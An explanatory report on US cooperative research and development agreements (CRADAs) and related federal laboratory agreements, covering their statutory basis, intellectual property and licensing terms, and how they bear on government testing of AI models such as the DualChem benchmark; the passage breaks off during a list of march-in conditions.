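# Cooperative research and development agreements between US federal laboratories and companies, and what they imply for government testing of AI models

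## What is a cooperative research and development agreement?

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract under which a US federal laboratory and an outside party, often a company, do research together. Each side can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and know-how. The outside party, called the collaborator, can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the collaborator. Congress created CRADAs in the 1980s to turn government research into American products. They are now also relevant to the government's testing of AI models, because the body that does much of this testing is part of a federal laboratory and works through voluntary agreements with companies.

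One such agreement produced DualChem, a set of 600 questions about laboratory chemistry whose answers could serve either legitimate research or someone who means harm. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that builds data and evaluations for AI systems, published it on October 28, 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents it as the first benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) to come out of the agreement, which Scale signed in February 2025 with the AI institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Scale contributed its experience in building evaluations, and the institute and other government specialists advised on the scope and on how to classify the questions. Scale executive Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government also picked the subject (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

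Both accounts call the contract a "Collaborative Research and Development Agreement". The statutory word is "cooperative", but FedScoop gives the abbreviation CRADA, so both almost certainly mean this type of agreement.

### What counts as a federal laboratory

Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code authorizes CRADAs. Under its definitions, any facility that a federal agency owns, leases or otherwise uses can qualify as a federal laboratory, even without laboratory equipment, if one of its substantial purposes is research, development or engineering by federal employees. NIST is a government-operated laboratory of this kind. Its permanent scientists are civil servants, and its director answers to the Secretary of Commerce.

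The Department of Energy owns Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, but contractors run them and employ the scientists. Congress also counts such government-owned, contractor-operated facilities as laboratories, but under slightly different tests. A facility with its own contract qualifies if its primary purpose is research and development or certain work on nuclear weapons. If several facilities share one contract, that work need only be a substantial purpose of the contract. The definition excludes facilities under the naval nuclear propulsion programme.

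An agency can permit the director of a government-operated laboratory to enter into CRADAs on the agency's behalf. The director of a contractor-operated laboratory can do so only within limits the agency has approved, either in a "joint work statement" (a proposal that describes the planned agreement and assigns responsibilities under it) or, since 2000, in an annual strategic plan. Presumably Congress wanted a federal official to review what a private contractor was about to promise in the government's name. The AI institute belongs to NIST, so the rules for government-operated laboratories apply to its agreements.

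### The definition, piece by piece

Congress put the whole definition of a CRADA into one long sentence, at subsection (d)(1), and nearly every phrase in it does some work.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) must have at least one federal laboratory and at least one non-federal party. Non-federal parties can include companies, partnerships, universities, foundations, state and local governments and, since an amendment in December 2024, the governments of US territories. Elsewhere, the statute lists "other Federal agencies" among the possible partners. Read together, the two provisions seem to mean that a second agency can join a CRADA only if a non-federal party also takes part.

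Under the agreement, the government may provide "personnel, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property, or other resources", with or without reimbursement. The collaborator may provide all of these and also funds. Subsection (b)(3) lets the laboratory keep the collaborator's money and use it to hire people for the project, who then do not count against the agency's limits on staff numbers. NIST's public description of its programme, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), confirms that a collaborator can cover some or all of NIST's costs. A company may therefore lawfully pay for the government scientists who work with it. This is more delicate when the scientists are testing the company's own product than when they are working with the company to develop a new alloy.

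Money cannot go the other way. Congress gave no reason for this in the text, but the end of the definition suggests one. There Congress excluded procurement contracts and cooperative agreements, as title 31 of the U.S. Code uses those terms:

- An agency uses a *procurement contract* to buy goods or services for its own use.
- It uses a *cooperative agreement* to transfer something of value, usually money, to a recipient for a public purpose, while staying substantially involved in the work. (A grant is much the same thing without the involvement.)

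Both have their own rules about how an agency selects the recipient and accounts for the spending. If an agency could pay a company under a CRADA, it could choose a favoured firm, call the arrangement joint research and avoid those rules. The ban on such payments prevents this. It also means that a "cooperative agreement" and a "cooperative research and development agreement" are legally different, despite their similar names.

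NIST therefore could not lawfully have paid Scale a fee for DualChem under the CRADA. A collaborator has to benefit in some other way, such as through access to government expertise, rights in the results or the standing that comes from having worked with a federal laboratory. The rules on ownership and secrecy matter so much in these agreements partly because they are a large part of what the laboratory has to offer.

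The contributions must go toward "specified research or development efforts", so the parties have to name a piece of work, not just promise to cooperate. Congress did not define how precisely they must name it, or where research ends and routine service begins. Designing a new chemistry benchmark is clearly research. Running a finished test on a company's latest model is a less obvious case, although evaluators often have to devise new tests for a new model, and that work looks like research.

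Finally, the work must be consistent with the laboratory's mission, which each agency must determine separately for each of its laboratories. A project may suit a weapons laboratory but not one that works on measurement standards. NIST also requires that the agreement present no conflict of interest for the agency or the project staff, and that NIST's approving officials accept it.

### The legal terms

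"Intellectual property" appears on both sides of the definition, and it covers several rights that behave quite differently.

A *patent* is a temporary right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The government grants it in exchange for a public description of how the invention works. *Copyright* protects original expression, such as the wording of a test question or the source code of a program, against copying, but does not protect the underlying ideas. A *trade secret* is information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A *licence* is permission from the holder of a right to do something the holder could otherwise forbid. An exclusive licence goes to only one party, while a non-exclusive licence can go to many.

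Trade secrecy is probably the most important legal protection for an AI model. A developer can patent a technique, and copyright covers its code, but the asset it guards most closely before a release is usually the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. If the weights leak, a court order cannot make them secret again.

The *Freedom of Information Act* (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. Agencies treat possible release as an ordinary condition of dealing with them. In January 2025, for example, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) carried a notice that all public comments were subject to release under the Act. A company that gives confidential material to a federal laboratory needs some assurance that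 a competitor cannot obtain it through a FOIA request. That assurance starts with the fourth exemption, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Congress refers to this exemption by number in the CRADA statute.

### Why Congress created CRADAs

In the late 1970s the federal government paid for about half of American research and development, and many in Congress thought that too little of what its laboratories found reached the market. Japanese and West German manufacturers were meanwhile gaining on American ones. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980 made it part of the laboratories' job to pass useful technology on to state and local governments and to industry. But companies considering joint work with a laboratory wanted to know beforehand who would own the results, and many laboratory directors still had no clear authority to decide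 that.

The Federal Technology Transfer Act of October 20, 1986, allowed agencies to let their government-operated laboratories sign CRADAs and promise patent rights to a collaborator in advance. It did so by adding what is now 15 U.S.C. 3710a to the 1980 law. President Reagan followed it with an executive order on April 10, 1987. He gave the Secretary of Defense six months to list technologies from military research that American industry and universities might be able to use. He also called for a task force on technology transfer, whose report was to include criteria for judging technology transfer's effect on the national economy.

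In November 1989, three years after the original act, Congress extended the authority to make these agreements to the large contractor-operated laboratories. It did so through the National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act, which it passed as part of that year's defence authorisation law. The titles of these statutes suggest that Congress wanted to transfer technology from the laboratories to industry and make the country more competitive.

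Congress instructed laboratory directors on how to choose among possible partners. They must give special consideration to small businesses and to consortia that include them, and must prefer business units in the United States that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. If a foreign company or government controls a possible partner, the director is to consider, where appropriate, whether the relevant foreign government lets American organisations enter into similar agreements.

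The statute gives preference to firms that will manufacture in the United States, whereas NIST says publicly that commercial products resulting from intellectual property developed under a CRADA "must be substantially manufactured in the United States". This difference hardly matters for a chemistry benchmark, but in general the statute, an agency's standard terms and a particular company's signed agreement can all differ, so it is unsafe to infer one from another.

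This history also explains why CRADAs are an awkward fit for AI testing. In 1986, Congress had in mind companies that needed a laboratory's help to turn an idea into a product, and that wanted exclusive rights and some years of secrecy so that their investment would pay off. A company that submits a finished AI model for testing already has its product. The most valuable result may be a finding that the model is dangerous, which nobody will want to commercialise and which the public may have a strong interest in knowing. The definition of a CRADA doesn't rule out such work, but Congress wrote the rules around it with commercialisation in mind.

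### NIST and its AI institute

NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards, from atomic clocks to encryption. It influences industry mostly through guidance and test methods that companies choose to adopt, so it is not a regulator in the usual sense. Its AI institute also depends on companies' consent.

The institute has had three names in about three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It still had that name on July 21, 2026, when Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Fall had resigned after three months as director and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. By late October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation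 and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The latest name follows an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, although the term usually means a machine far more capable than any human (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, so an agreement from 2025 presumably keeps its old wording.

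The renaming can confuse readers of the documents. Sehwag writes that Scale signed its agreement with CAISSI in February 2025, when the body was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The institute's own web page still lists assessments from the summer of 2026 under the name CAISI, below a description of its work that refers throughout to "SI systems".

That description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists several jobs for the institute. The institute is to be industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including possible back doors in adversaries' systems, and represents American interests abroad against regulation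 that the US government considers burdensome. The institute therefore tests companies' models while also, to some extent, advocating for the industry that builds them.

To do the testing, the institute is to establish "voluntary agreements with private sector SI developers and evaluators". Scale is an evaluator in this case because it helped to build a test. The developers include companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The institute needs access to those models, sometimes before release. "Voluntary" means that a company may decline. The agreement could be a CRADA or one of several other instruments that a federal laboratory can use.

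## Which kinds of agreement can a federal laboratory sign, and how is one made?

NIST offers outside parties several kinds of agreement, and the CRADA is the most elaborate. NIST's public list, *Collaborative Agreements* (2023), begins with agreements that cover only the transfer of information or materials.

### The lighter agreements

A *non-disclosure agreement* lets a company give NIST confidential information, often so that both sides can decide whether a joint project is worth starting. Recipients promise to keep the information secret, but nobody promises to do any research. NIST warns in its FAQ that a scientist who has received such information may not pass it to anyone who has not signed, even a colleague who does similar research. If NIST relied on such an agreement to test an AI model, everyone on the team who saw the company's secrets would have to sign. A CRADA has its own confidentiality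 terms, so a company that signs one does not need a separate non-disclosure agreement.

*Transfer agreements* cover research materials, data and software. Materials and data can go into or out of NIST, while the software agreement allows only non-commercial use. AI models fit these forms imperfectly. A model's weights are arguably data, and the program that runs them is software. If a company keeps both on its own servers and lets testers query the model, it transfers neither.

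Under a *research collaboration agreement*, NIST and the outside party do research together with a simplified research plan. They can include confidentiality and material-transfer terms in the same document, and NIST assumes that they will exchange results. The outside party cannot contribute money and gets no option to license NIST's share of a jointly owned invention. The agreement also leaves open who has rights in "foreground" intellectual property, meaning whatever the project produces. These terms are reasonable if neither side expects to invent something it can sell, which may well be true of a safety test.

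Under a CRADA, the collaborator can pay towards NIST's costs, obtain an exclusive option to license NIST's inventions, and ask NIST to keep research results confidential for up to five years.

NIST also has variants of the CRADA. Its *Model Agreements*, a list of downloadable forms, includes one for lending equipment. Another variant, the consortium CRADA, is for larger groups, and every non-federal member signs the same terms. In the sample agreement for its *Food Nutrition and Safety (FNS) Measurements and Methods Consortium*, NIST supervises the work and names a manager. An appendix lists the staff, equipment and materials that each side contributes.

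NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) also uses consortium CRADAs. In its published template, NCCoE states that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Agreement" (NCCoE, 2022). That term makes sense when competing vendors contribute products to a shared project and none wants the government to pick a winner, but it would be a serious obstacle in an agreement to test one company's AI model. Congress did not forbid product evaluation under a CRADA, and NIST can change the template's terms for a different purpose.

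### Memoranda of understanding and the laws behind them

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do together. The US Geological Survey, another federal science agency, tells its staff that such documents are not binding, whatever their title, and that they must use very broad terms and should cite a clear legal authority. NIST does not have to follow these rules. A document that NIST called a memorandum could in principle contain binding promises about confidentiality, so its terms and legal basis matter more than its name.

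NIST has several possible legal bases for agreements besides the CRADA statute. Under section 3710a(f) of the U.S. Code, nothing in the CRADA provisions is meant to limit an agency's existing authorities.

The broadest authority is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 272*, which sets out what NIST is for. NIST cites subsections (b) and (c) as its "programmatic authorities". They allow it to advise industry, cooperate with companies on standard practices and develop test methods for computers. A memorandum that promised only this kind of cooperation would hardly need any other legal authority.

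Subsection (b)(4) is broader and lets NIST make contracts, "cooperative research and development arrangements", grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions". "Other transactions" are normally agreements outside the usual kinds of government contract or grant, so many of the rules for those kinds don't apply. Congress added that phrase in August 2022, together with permission for NIST to set whatever terms it considers appropriate. NIST can therefore do joint research with a company under an agreement that sounds like a CRADA but is authorized by a different law.

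Congress repeated this power in the section on AI standards enacted in January 2021. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 278h–1* lets NIST's director support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including benchmarks and ways to audit those systems. Since 2022 the director has also been able to establish testbeds to look for vulnerabilities. This section fits AI testing more closely than a law about technology transfer does.

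But agreements under NIST's other two provisions don't get the CRADA statute's five-year protection for results. That protection covers research under the chapter of the Code that contains section 3710a, and both provisions are in a different chapter. A company that signed under either one could still rely on FOIA's fourth exemption for the secrets it handed over, but NIST would probably have no equivalent ground for withholding findings that its own staff had produced.

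The Commerce Department has another authority that suits companies less well. *15 U.S.C. § 1525*, as published by FindLaw, lets the Secretary carry out special studies for those who pay the cost, and undertake joint projects with nonprofit, research or public organisations. The partners must divide joint project costs fairly, unless the Secretary waives some of them under approved regulations. It is doubtful whether a company that sells access to AI models counts as a "research organization".

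The department's lawyers have also interpreted this power narrowly. The Department of Commerce's *Joint Project Agreements*, a page archived in 2008, says the work must be essential to a departmental programme, and the department must be unable to do it as well without the partner. The lawyers warned against using such projects to get round the rules on procurement and grants, for example through an agreement in which the department mainly provides money.

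### The Energy Department and the Navy

The Department of Energy (DOE) gives detailed directives to the contractors that run most of its laboratories. It replaced its CRADA directive on August 5, 2026, and loosened the rules in several ways.

The previous directive (DOE 2016) required the outside party to collaborate in the research, not just contribute money or equipment, although it could pay the whole cost. The laboratory also had to tell the outside party about other kinds of agreement. The new directive (DOE 2026) requires only what the statute does, that the outside party provide funds, staff, equipment or other resources, so a company that only pays now seems to qualify.

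DOE also raised the maximum protection period for commercially valuable results from five years to 30, as Congress had allowed in 2021. A laboratory that wants the longer period must explain why the information could take that long to reach the market. This would be hard to argue for a test of an AI model that its developer plans to release in a month.

A company that wants to pay a laboratory for work, rather than share the work, can sponsor what DOE calls a *strategic partnership project*. The laboratory then does the work or provides its facilities. DOE's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026) describes one aim of the programme as giving outsiders access to specialised facilities and expertise when private ones are inadequate. The work must not put the laboratory in direct competition with American companies. Private firms already sell AI evaluations, so a laboratory that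 ran routine tests for a fee could break this rule. A test that needed classified knowledge of nuclear weapons would be much easier to justify.

DOE's *user-facility agreements* give outside researchers time on large shared equipment, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers. Users who intend to publish their results generally pay nothing, while users who want to keep them private pay the full cost. This makes the price of secrecy unusually explicit, whereas the parties to a CRADA negotiate it along with many other terms.

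The Navy has a type of agreement that is closer to a product test. In a standard CRADA, Navy and outside researchers work together. The Naval Postgraduate School's *CRADAs and LP-CRADAs* also describes a "limited purpose" version, in which the parties exchange existing equipment, data or material but do no joint work. One party might provide a device so the other can test whether it suits some purpose. Both parties must have an interest in the outcome, and they must report the results. The school says this agreement is no substitute for a technical services agreement, so a company cannot use it merely to get a service from the Navy.

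If a model replaces the device, this looks a lot like a pre-deployment evaluation. The Navy bases the limited-purpose version on section 3710a, the same law that NIST uses, which suggests that a CRADA does not need two teams working side by side. The Navy's reading does not bind NIST, and a court might disagree with it, but it is harder to argue in light of that reading that testing a company's finished product can never be CRADA work.

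### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The programme aims to speed up scientific research by combining AI with DOE's supercomputers and data. Trump told the Secretary of Energy to find ways to work with outside partners that have advanced AI, data or computing power, and named CRADAs and user-facility partnerships as two options. He also asked for standard partnership terms, including agreements on sharing data and models.

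In December 2025 DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI described its agreement as a memorandum of understanding. Such a memorandum may lead to a CRADA with a particular laboratory, but it is not evidence that one exists.

NIST's part in the programme involves two other kinds of agreement. NIST (2026) announced on August 4 that it was joining, and ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that NIST had signed a memorandum of understanding with DOE's Office of Science. The two agencies plan to collaborate on subjects such as quantum science, biotechnology and materials design. Two agencies cannot sign a CRADA by themselves.

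NIST is carrying out two of its Genesis projects through AI centres that it set up with MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. One centre is for manufacturing and the other is for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. NIST is paying for them through a $20 million award, which a CRADA could not have covered.

### The agreements compared

The table gives the usual terms. Individual agreements can depart from them, within the limits of the law that each one rests on.

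| Vehicle | Money allowed | Ownership terms | Protection of results | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Normally none | Normally unchanged | Covers information handed over, not new research | Talks before a project |
| Material, data or software transfer agreement | Normally none | Provider normally keeps what it sends | Depends on the agreement | Sharing a sample, dataset or program |
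| Research collaboration agreement | None from the outside party | Leaves open the rights in what the project produces | Can include confidentiality terms | Small joint project with little commercial value |
| CRADA | Collaborator may pay the laboratory, never the reverse | Each side can own its staff's inventions; collaborator gets a licence option | Up to five years, or 30 if the agency approves | Joint research with a company |
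| Consortium CRADA | As for a CRADA | Members may have to share licensing options | As for a CRADA | Shared problem across an industry |
| Navy limited-purpose CRADA | Parties exchange equipment, data or material | Protects each party's intellectual property | Protects data, but the parties must report results | Trying out existing equipment or material |
| DOE strategic partnership project | Sponsor pays | Depends on the contract | Protects properly marked confidential information | Specialist work that private facilities cannot do |
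| DOE user-facility agreement | Free if the user will publish; otherwise full cost | Depends on the agreement | Paying users can keep results private | Time on a large instrument |
| Memorandum of understanding | Normally none | Normally none | Normally none | Statement of shared plans |
| Contract or "other transaction" under NIST's own statutes | Either direction | Negotiable | Ordinary FOIA exemptions | Work that fits no standard form |

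### How NIST makes a CRADA

A CRADA often starts with a scientist. In one example from an archived NIST guide, a company is working on a technology similar to NIST's and wants to collaborate. In another, NIST has a technology that could help a whole industry and publicly invites firms to form a consortium.

The scientist and the company first write a research plan describing what each will do and contribute. In the standard form, NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), the plan is part of an appendix. The main text mostly covers rights and duties, so a reader would have to look in the appendix to learn what the parties had agreed to test.

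NIST then has to check for conflicts of interest, which its own policy prohibits. Congress was less strict, telling each agency to review its standards of conduct and make sure they covered likely situations, such as a former employee negotiating a CRADA with their former agency. If an agency cannot resolve such conflicts under existing law, it must propose changes to Congress. This check matters for the institute because AI specialists often move between companies and government.

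The proposal goes through the laboratory's management to NIST's Technology Partnerships Office, which administers all of NIST's CRADAs. NIST must approve each agreement before work begins. NIST policy sets the office's role, because Congress let each agency decide how to organise its approvals.

The agreement takes effect once all the parties have signed it. The 2018 form has a separate place for exceptions and changes to the standard terms, so NIST expects some collaborators to negotiate. NIST posted a newer version, *Sample CRADA* (2026), on August 4, 2026. An agreement that a company signed in 2024 or 2025 may follow an older form and include its own exceptions.

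Congress also let agency heads choose whether to review agreements from government-operated laboratories. If an agency head wants the chance to reject or change them, each agreement must allow 30 days for this, starting when the laboratory's director presents it. An agency head who rejects or changes an agreement must explain why in writing. Because the review is optional, a NIST CRADA does not necessarily need the Secretary of Commerce's personal approval.

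Each agency must also keep a record of all its CRADAs. The provision does not require the record to be public, but NIST should at least be able to produce a complete list of the CRADAs it has signed.

### The extra step for contractor-run laboratories

At a laboratory run by a contractor, the contractor must normally submit the proposed CRADA to the agency, along with a joint work statement if the agency requires one. DOE also expects this statement to set out the funding. The agency then has 30 days to approve the documents, reject them or ask for changes. The contractor cannot sign before the agency approves, although the agency can waive the whole review requirement.

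The contractor, rather than DOE, also usually becomes a party to the agreement. But DOE runs the National Energy Technology Laboratory with its own employees, and the laboratory's *Short Form CRADA* (2026) names the department as the party.

DOE can shorten the process with a "master scope of work", a description of a type of project that a DOE contracting officer approves once. The contractor can then decide that a new project fits the description, subject to later checks. DOE formerly limited this to routine work and ruled it out for classified projects, but the 2026 directive allows it for classified work with specific permission from security officials. The directive also lets contracting officers delegate the approval of low-risk CRADAs to the contractor, for types of work that DOE has already approved. DOE's managers must withdraw this power if a contractor misuses it.

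A laboratory that needs to start quickly can also ask for a preliminary decision and begin work at its own risk. Under the previous directive, the contracting officer tried to answer within three business days, and the laboratory then had ten to submit a signed agreement. AI companies release new models every few months, so a process that takes days is far more useful to them than one that takes months.

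### Choosing between possible partners

Laboratory directors choose partners with guidance from Congress, which prefers small firms, American manufacturing, and companies whose home countries offer similar access. Agencies have turned some of these preferences into firmer rules, though different agencies have sometimes chosen different ones.

NIST's manufacturing rule covers products that embody CRADA inventions and will be sold or used by the company in the United States. NIST also says that the collaborator must agree to do its share of the joint research substantially in the United States. This requirement could matter more to a frontier developer than the manufacturing rule. Google DeepMind, for instance, is headquartered in London and might have to assign the work to staff in the United States or negotiate an exception.

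In its directive, DOE tells contractors to prefer "U.S.-owned businesses", but the statutory preference is for business units *located* in the United States, so a foreign company's American subsidiary could benefit from the statutory preference but not from DOE's. DOE also screens projects that involve "Countries of Risk" and does not pursue those projects in restricted fields of technology unless it grants an exemption. The Naval Postgraduate School, by contrast, lists foreign companies and individuals among its possible partners.

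These rules don't require a laboratory to treat competing companies the same way. A small AI company may get special consideration, but it has no right to a CRADA just because a larger competitor has one.

### What speaks for each vehicle

A non-disclosure agreement is probably enough for a first conversation about an unreleased model. It is quick to sign and commits nobody to a project. Once government staff begin to test the model, the parties also need to agree on what they will do with the findings, which a promise to protect the company's secrets does not settle.

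A research collaboration agreement can cover the testing with less paperwork than a CRADA. Its ban on outside money may be an advantage, because nobody can suspect a company of buying a good result if it cannot pay the people who test its model. But NIST does not advertise the five-year protection of results for this kind of agreement, and a company might not want to share its most sensitive material without that protection.

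This protection is the main argument for a CRADA. The CRADA also has a settled form, and an office at NIST knows how to process it. But the parties have to work through terms on patents and exclusive licences that may be irrelevant to a safety test. The Navy's limited-purpose CRADA suggests that a laboratory could use a simpler agreement under the same law. NIST's published list has no exact equivalent, but section 3710a doesn't limit such agreements to the Navy.

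An agreement under NIST's AI statute would give the director the most freedom to write terms that fit the work, such as a fixed date for publishing a summary. A company's lawyers might like it less, because it has fewer standard terms and weaker legal protection for test results. The problem with a paid project of the kind DOE offers is that the tester would be working for the company whose product it was judging.

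A memorandum of understanding is the easiest agreement to announce and usually commits the parties to the least. A company and a laboratory might sign one to declare their general aims, along with a non-disclosure agreement to start talking and a CRADA for the tests themselves. A press release that mentions only a memorandum therefore does not rule out a CRADA.

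## Who owns what is invented or written under an agreement?

When a company and a laboratory sign a CRADA, they agree in advance who will own the results. An invention usually belongs to the side that employs the inventor. Congress set the main terms in section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, and NIST filled in the rest in its 2018 form. The newer sample that NIST posted in August 2026 may differ in places, but NIST's public description of the programme, last updated in September 2025, gives the same basic rule.

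### What counts as a CRADA invention

NIST's form covers any invention "conceived under this CRADA" that is or may be patentable. In patent law, an inventor *conceives* an invention when they form a complete idea of it, and usually *reduces it to practice* by making it work, which can be months later. Suppose an AI developer already has a complete idea for a new safeguard and first gets it to work during joint tests with NIST. Because the developer conceived it earlier, it is a "background invention" and the government gets no rights in it. NETL, the Energy Department laboratory that signs CRADAs in the department's name, also covers inventions first reduced to practice under the agreement. Under NETL's terms, the government would get a licence to the same safeguard.

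Anything the researchers conceive after the agreement expires is not a CRADA invention, even if the research continues. But the clauses on ownership and licensing survive the expiry, so the collaborator keeps its option on something a NIST scientist conceived in the final week. Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. A company that thought it was close to a valuable idea could in principle end the agreement before conceiving it, but it would need good records to show that the idea came afterwards.

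Most of what an AI test produces is not an invention. If testers find that a model gives useful advice on making a toxin, they have found a fact, which nobody can patent. A new technique for blocking that advice might be patentable, but American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, which rules out a good deal of software. For AI testing, the clauses on data and copyright will probably matter more often than those on patents.

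### Who owns an invention

When the company's employees invent something alone, Congress requires the laboratory to let the company keep the invention. In exchange, the company "normally" grants the government a licence to use it. NIST's form omits "normally", so the company always grants the licence unless the parties negotiate an exception. The company must consult NIST before applying for a patent, but has no duty to apply. Congress also lets a laboratory waive in advance any ownership claim the government might have in such an invention, as long as the government keeps its licence.

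If NIST's employees invent something alone, NIST owns the invention and the company gets an option to license it. Federal law also allows a laboratory to transfer the patent itself, but NIST's form agreement offers only a licence.

If both sides contribute to an invention, they own it together. The company is responsible for filing the US patent application, but if it hasn't done so within six months of the inventors' disclosure, NIST may file instead. Whoever files pays the costs and controls the application, and the other side must help. US patent law normally lets each co-owner use the invention without asking or paying the other. The company might still want an exclusive licence to NIST's share, because otherwise NIST could license that share to a competitor.

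*An invention made before the agreement, or outside it, stays with its owner.* This covers a developer's older patents and whatever its other teams invent while the agreement is running, so NIST gains no patent rights in a company's model by testing it. NIST also keeps its own older inventions. Congress lets a laboratory license an older government invention to a collaborator if the patent application predates the agreement and the invention falls directly within the planned work. NIST's form doesn't include such a license, so a company that needs one of NIST's older patents must negotiate for it separately.

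That gap has been less of a problem for companies than it sounds, at least at other laboratories. In 2009 a licensing official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) said that its CRADAs listed each side's relevant older patents but did not license them. In practice, the official said, NIH would never sue a partner for using NIH's patents solely in the joint research. A company that wanted to sell a product based on those patents needed a separate licence, and NIH had to give public notice before granting an exclusive one.

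### The government-use licence

The government can use any CRADA invention, whoever owns it. Its licence is non-exclusive, non-transferable, irrevocable and "paid-up", so the government owes no royalties. The licence applies worldwide and covers use "by or on behalf of the Government", so a contractor can use the invention for government work.

For an invention that the company made alone, Congress required that any use on behalf of the government be for "research or other Government purposes". The provision on inventions that a laboratory employee helped to make omits this phrase, but it is hard to think of such a use that the phrase would exclude.

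A patent licence only gives permission to use an invention. If a developer patented a safeguard it invented during a CRADA, the government could hire a contractor to build a version for federal agencies. The developer wouldn't have to hand over its code under this clause, or share the know-how that makes the safeguard work well. When the government uses an invention that its staff helped to make, it also must not publicly disclose confidential commercial information.

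Companies have worried that a paid-up licence would let the government set up a rival supplier. A licensing manager at Los Alamos said in 2009 that the government's rights were not negotiable but were not meant to create a competitor to the licensee. The NIH official said the government mostly used the licence to continue its own research, and would typically rather buy a finished product than manufacture one.

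For five years from October 2000, Congress let officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, waive the licence. They could do so if keeping it would substantially inhibit the commercialisation of an invention that served an important national security mission.

### The option on an exclusive licence

The main commercial attraction of a CRADA is the collaborator's option to take an exclusive licence in a "pre-negotiated field of use". The laboratory must ensure that the collaborator has this option for any invention that a laboratory employee helped to make. If there are several collaborators, the laboratory must offer them rights that together cover what one exclusive licence would.

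A field of use is one part of the market for an invention. A company might have the sole right to use a new sensor in food factories, while NIST remained free to license the same sensor to hospitals. NIST's form defines the field by the subject of the research plan, so a loosely written plan can grant more rights than NIST intended or leave the parties arguing about what it covers. The National Cancer Institute's *CRADA Information Sheet* is stricter. It requires the plan to describe any experiments that could lead to an invention covered by a licence option.

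The option guarantees only a negotiation over a licence, and the parties still have to agree on territory, markets, duration and royalties. Under the guidance in NIST's form, the terms should resemble those usual in the field for inventions of similar commercial potential, and the royalty should reflect what each side contributed to the invention.

The clock starts when NIST tells the company that it intends to file a *non-provisional* patent application, the full version that the patent office examines. For an invention that NIST's employees made alone, the dates could run as follows:

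- **March 1, 2027:** NIST gives notice that it intends to file.
- **June 1, 2027:** The option lapses unless the company has exercised it in writing. The company does so on this last day, and NIST receives the letter the same day.
- **December 1, 2027:** The six months for negotiation end, unless both sides agree to three more.
- **March 1, 2028:** The extended talks end. If there is still no deal, NIST can license the invention to anyone.

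A company that exercised its option on April 1 would reach the end of the ordinary negotiating period on October 1, so waiting until the last day adds two months. NIST may also have filed a provisional application up to a year before the full one, to secure an early filing date. In that case, almost two years could pass between the first filing and the end of the talks. That wait is tolerable for a company planning a factory, but an AI developer might have replaced the model several times by then.

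The timetable for a joint invention is the same, except that it starts when either side gives notice. NETL gives its partners a 12-month option, so they have much longer to find out whether an invention is worth paying for.

A company with an exclusive licence can sue infringers. But NIST does not warrant that an invention is free of other people's patents, and the company must cover any claims against the government that arise from the company's use of NIST's results.

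### How licence negotiations go

The Los Alamos manager said the process started with an ordinary letter from the company, followed by a licence that the parties amended as the laboratory's scientists produced more patents. NIH worked the same way and had amended some of its HIV diagnostics agreements as many as seven times over twenty years. Its official took the amendments as a sign that the technology was valuable.

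Both laboratories negotiated the financial terms of licences separately from the CRADA. Los Alamos might accept a small initial payment from a start-up in return for higher royalties later, or for shares in the company. NIH did not take shares. It set its prices largely by looking at comparable deals, and it had many to draw on because it was signing 250 to 300 agreements a year. At both laboratories, a company with an exclusive licence generally also had to pay the patent costs.

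Licensees also had to show progress. Los Alamos used minimum royalties or milestones to keep companies from leaving a technology undeveloped, and renegotiated them when business conditions changed. It had terminated some licences, but only after those talks failed and it concluded that the company could no longer bring the technology to market. NIST (2016), in its model non-exclusive patent licence, uses a regulatory standard called "practical application", which requires that the invention is being used and that its benefits are available to the public on reasonable terms.

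Few CRADAs at NIST seem to lead to a licence. NIST's *Technology Partnerships Office FY25 Snapshot* (2025) reports 234 new CRADAs and 26 new licences of all kinds. The comparison is rough, because a licence can follow years after the research and need not come from a CRADA. Still, it suggests that most collaborators sign CRADAs for reasons other than an exclusive licence.

### When the government can force a further licence

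An exclusive licence could leave an important invention with a company that can't supply it, or won't. For that situation, the government keeps what practitioners call "march-in rights". It can require the company to license the invention to another responsible applicant on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if the company refuses. Congress limited this to "exceptional circumstances" in which at least one of these conditions holds:

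- The licence is necessary to meet health or safety needs that the company is not reasonably satisfying.
- The licence is necessary to meet requirements for public use that federal regulations specify, and the company is not reasonably satisfying them.
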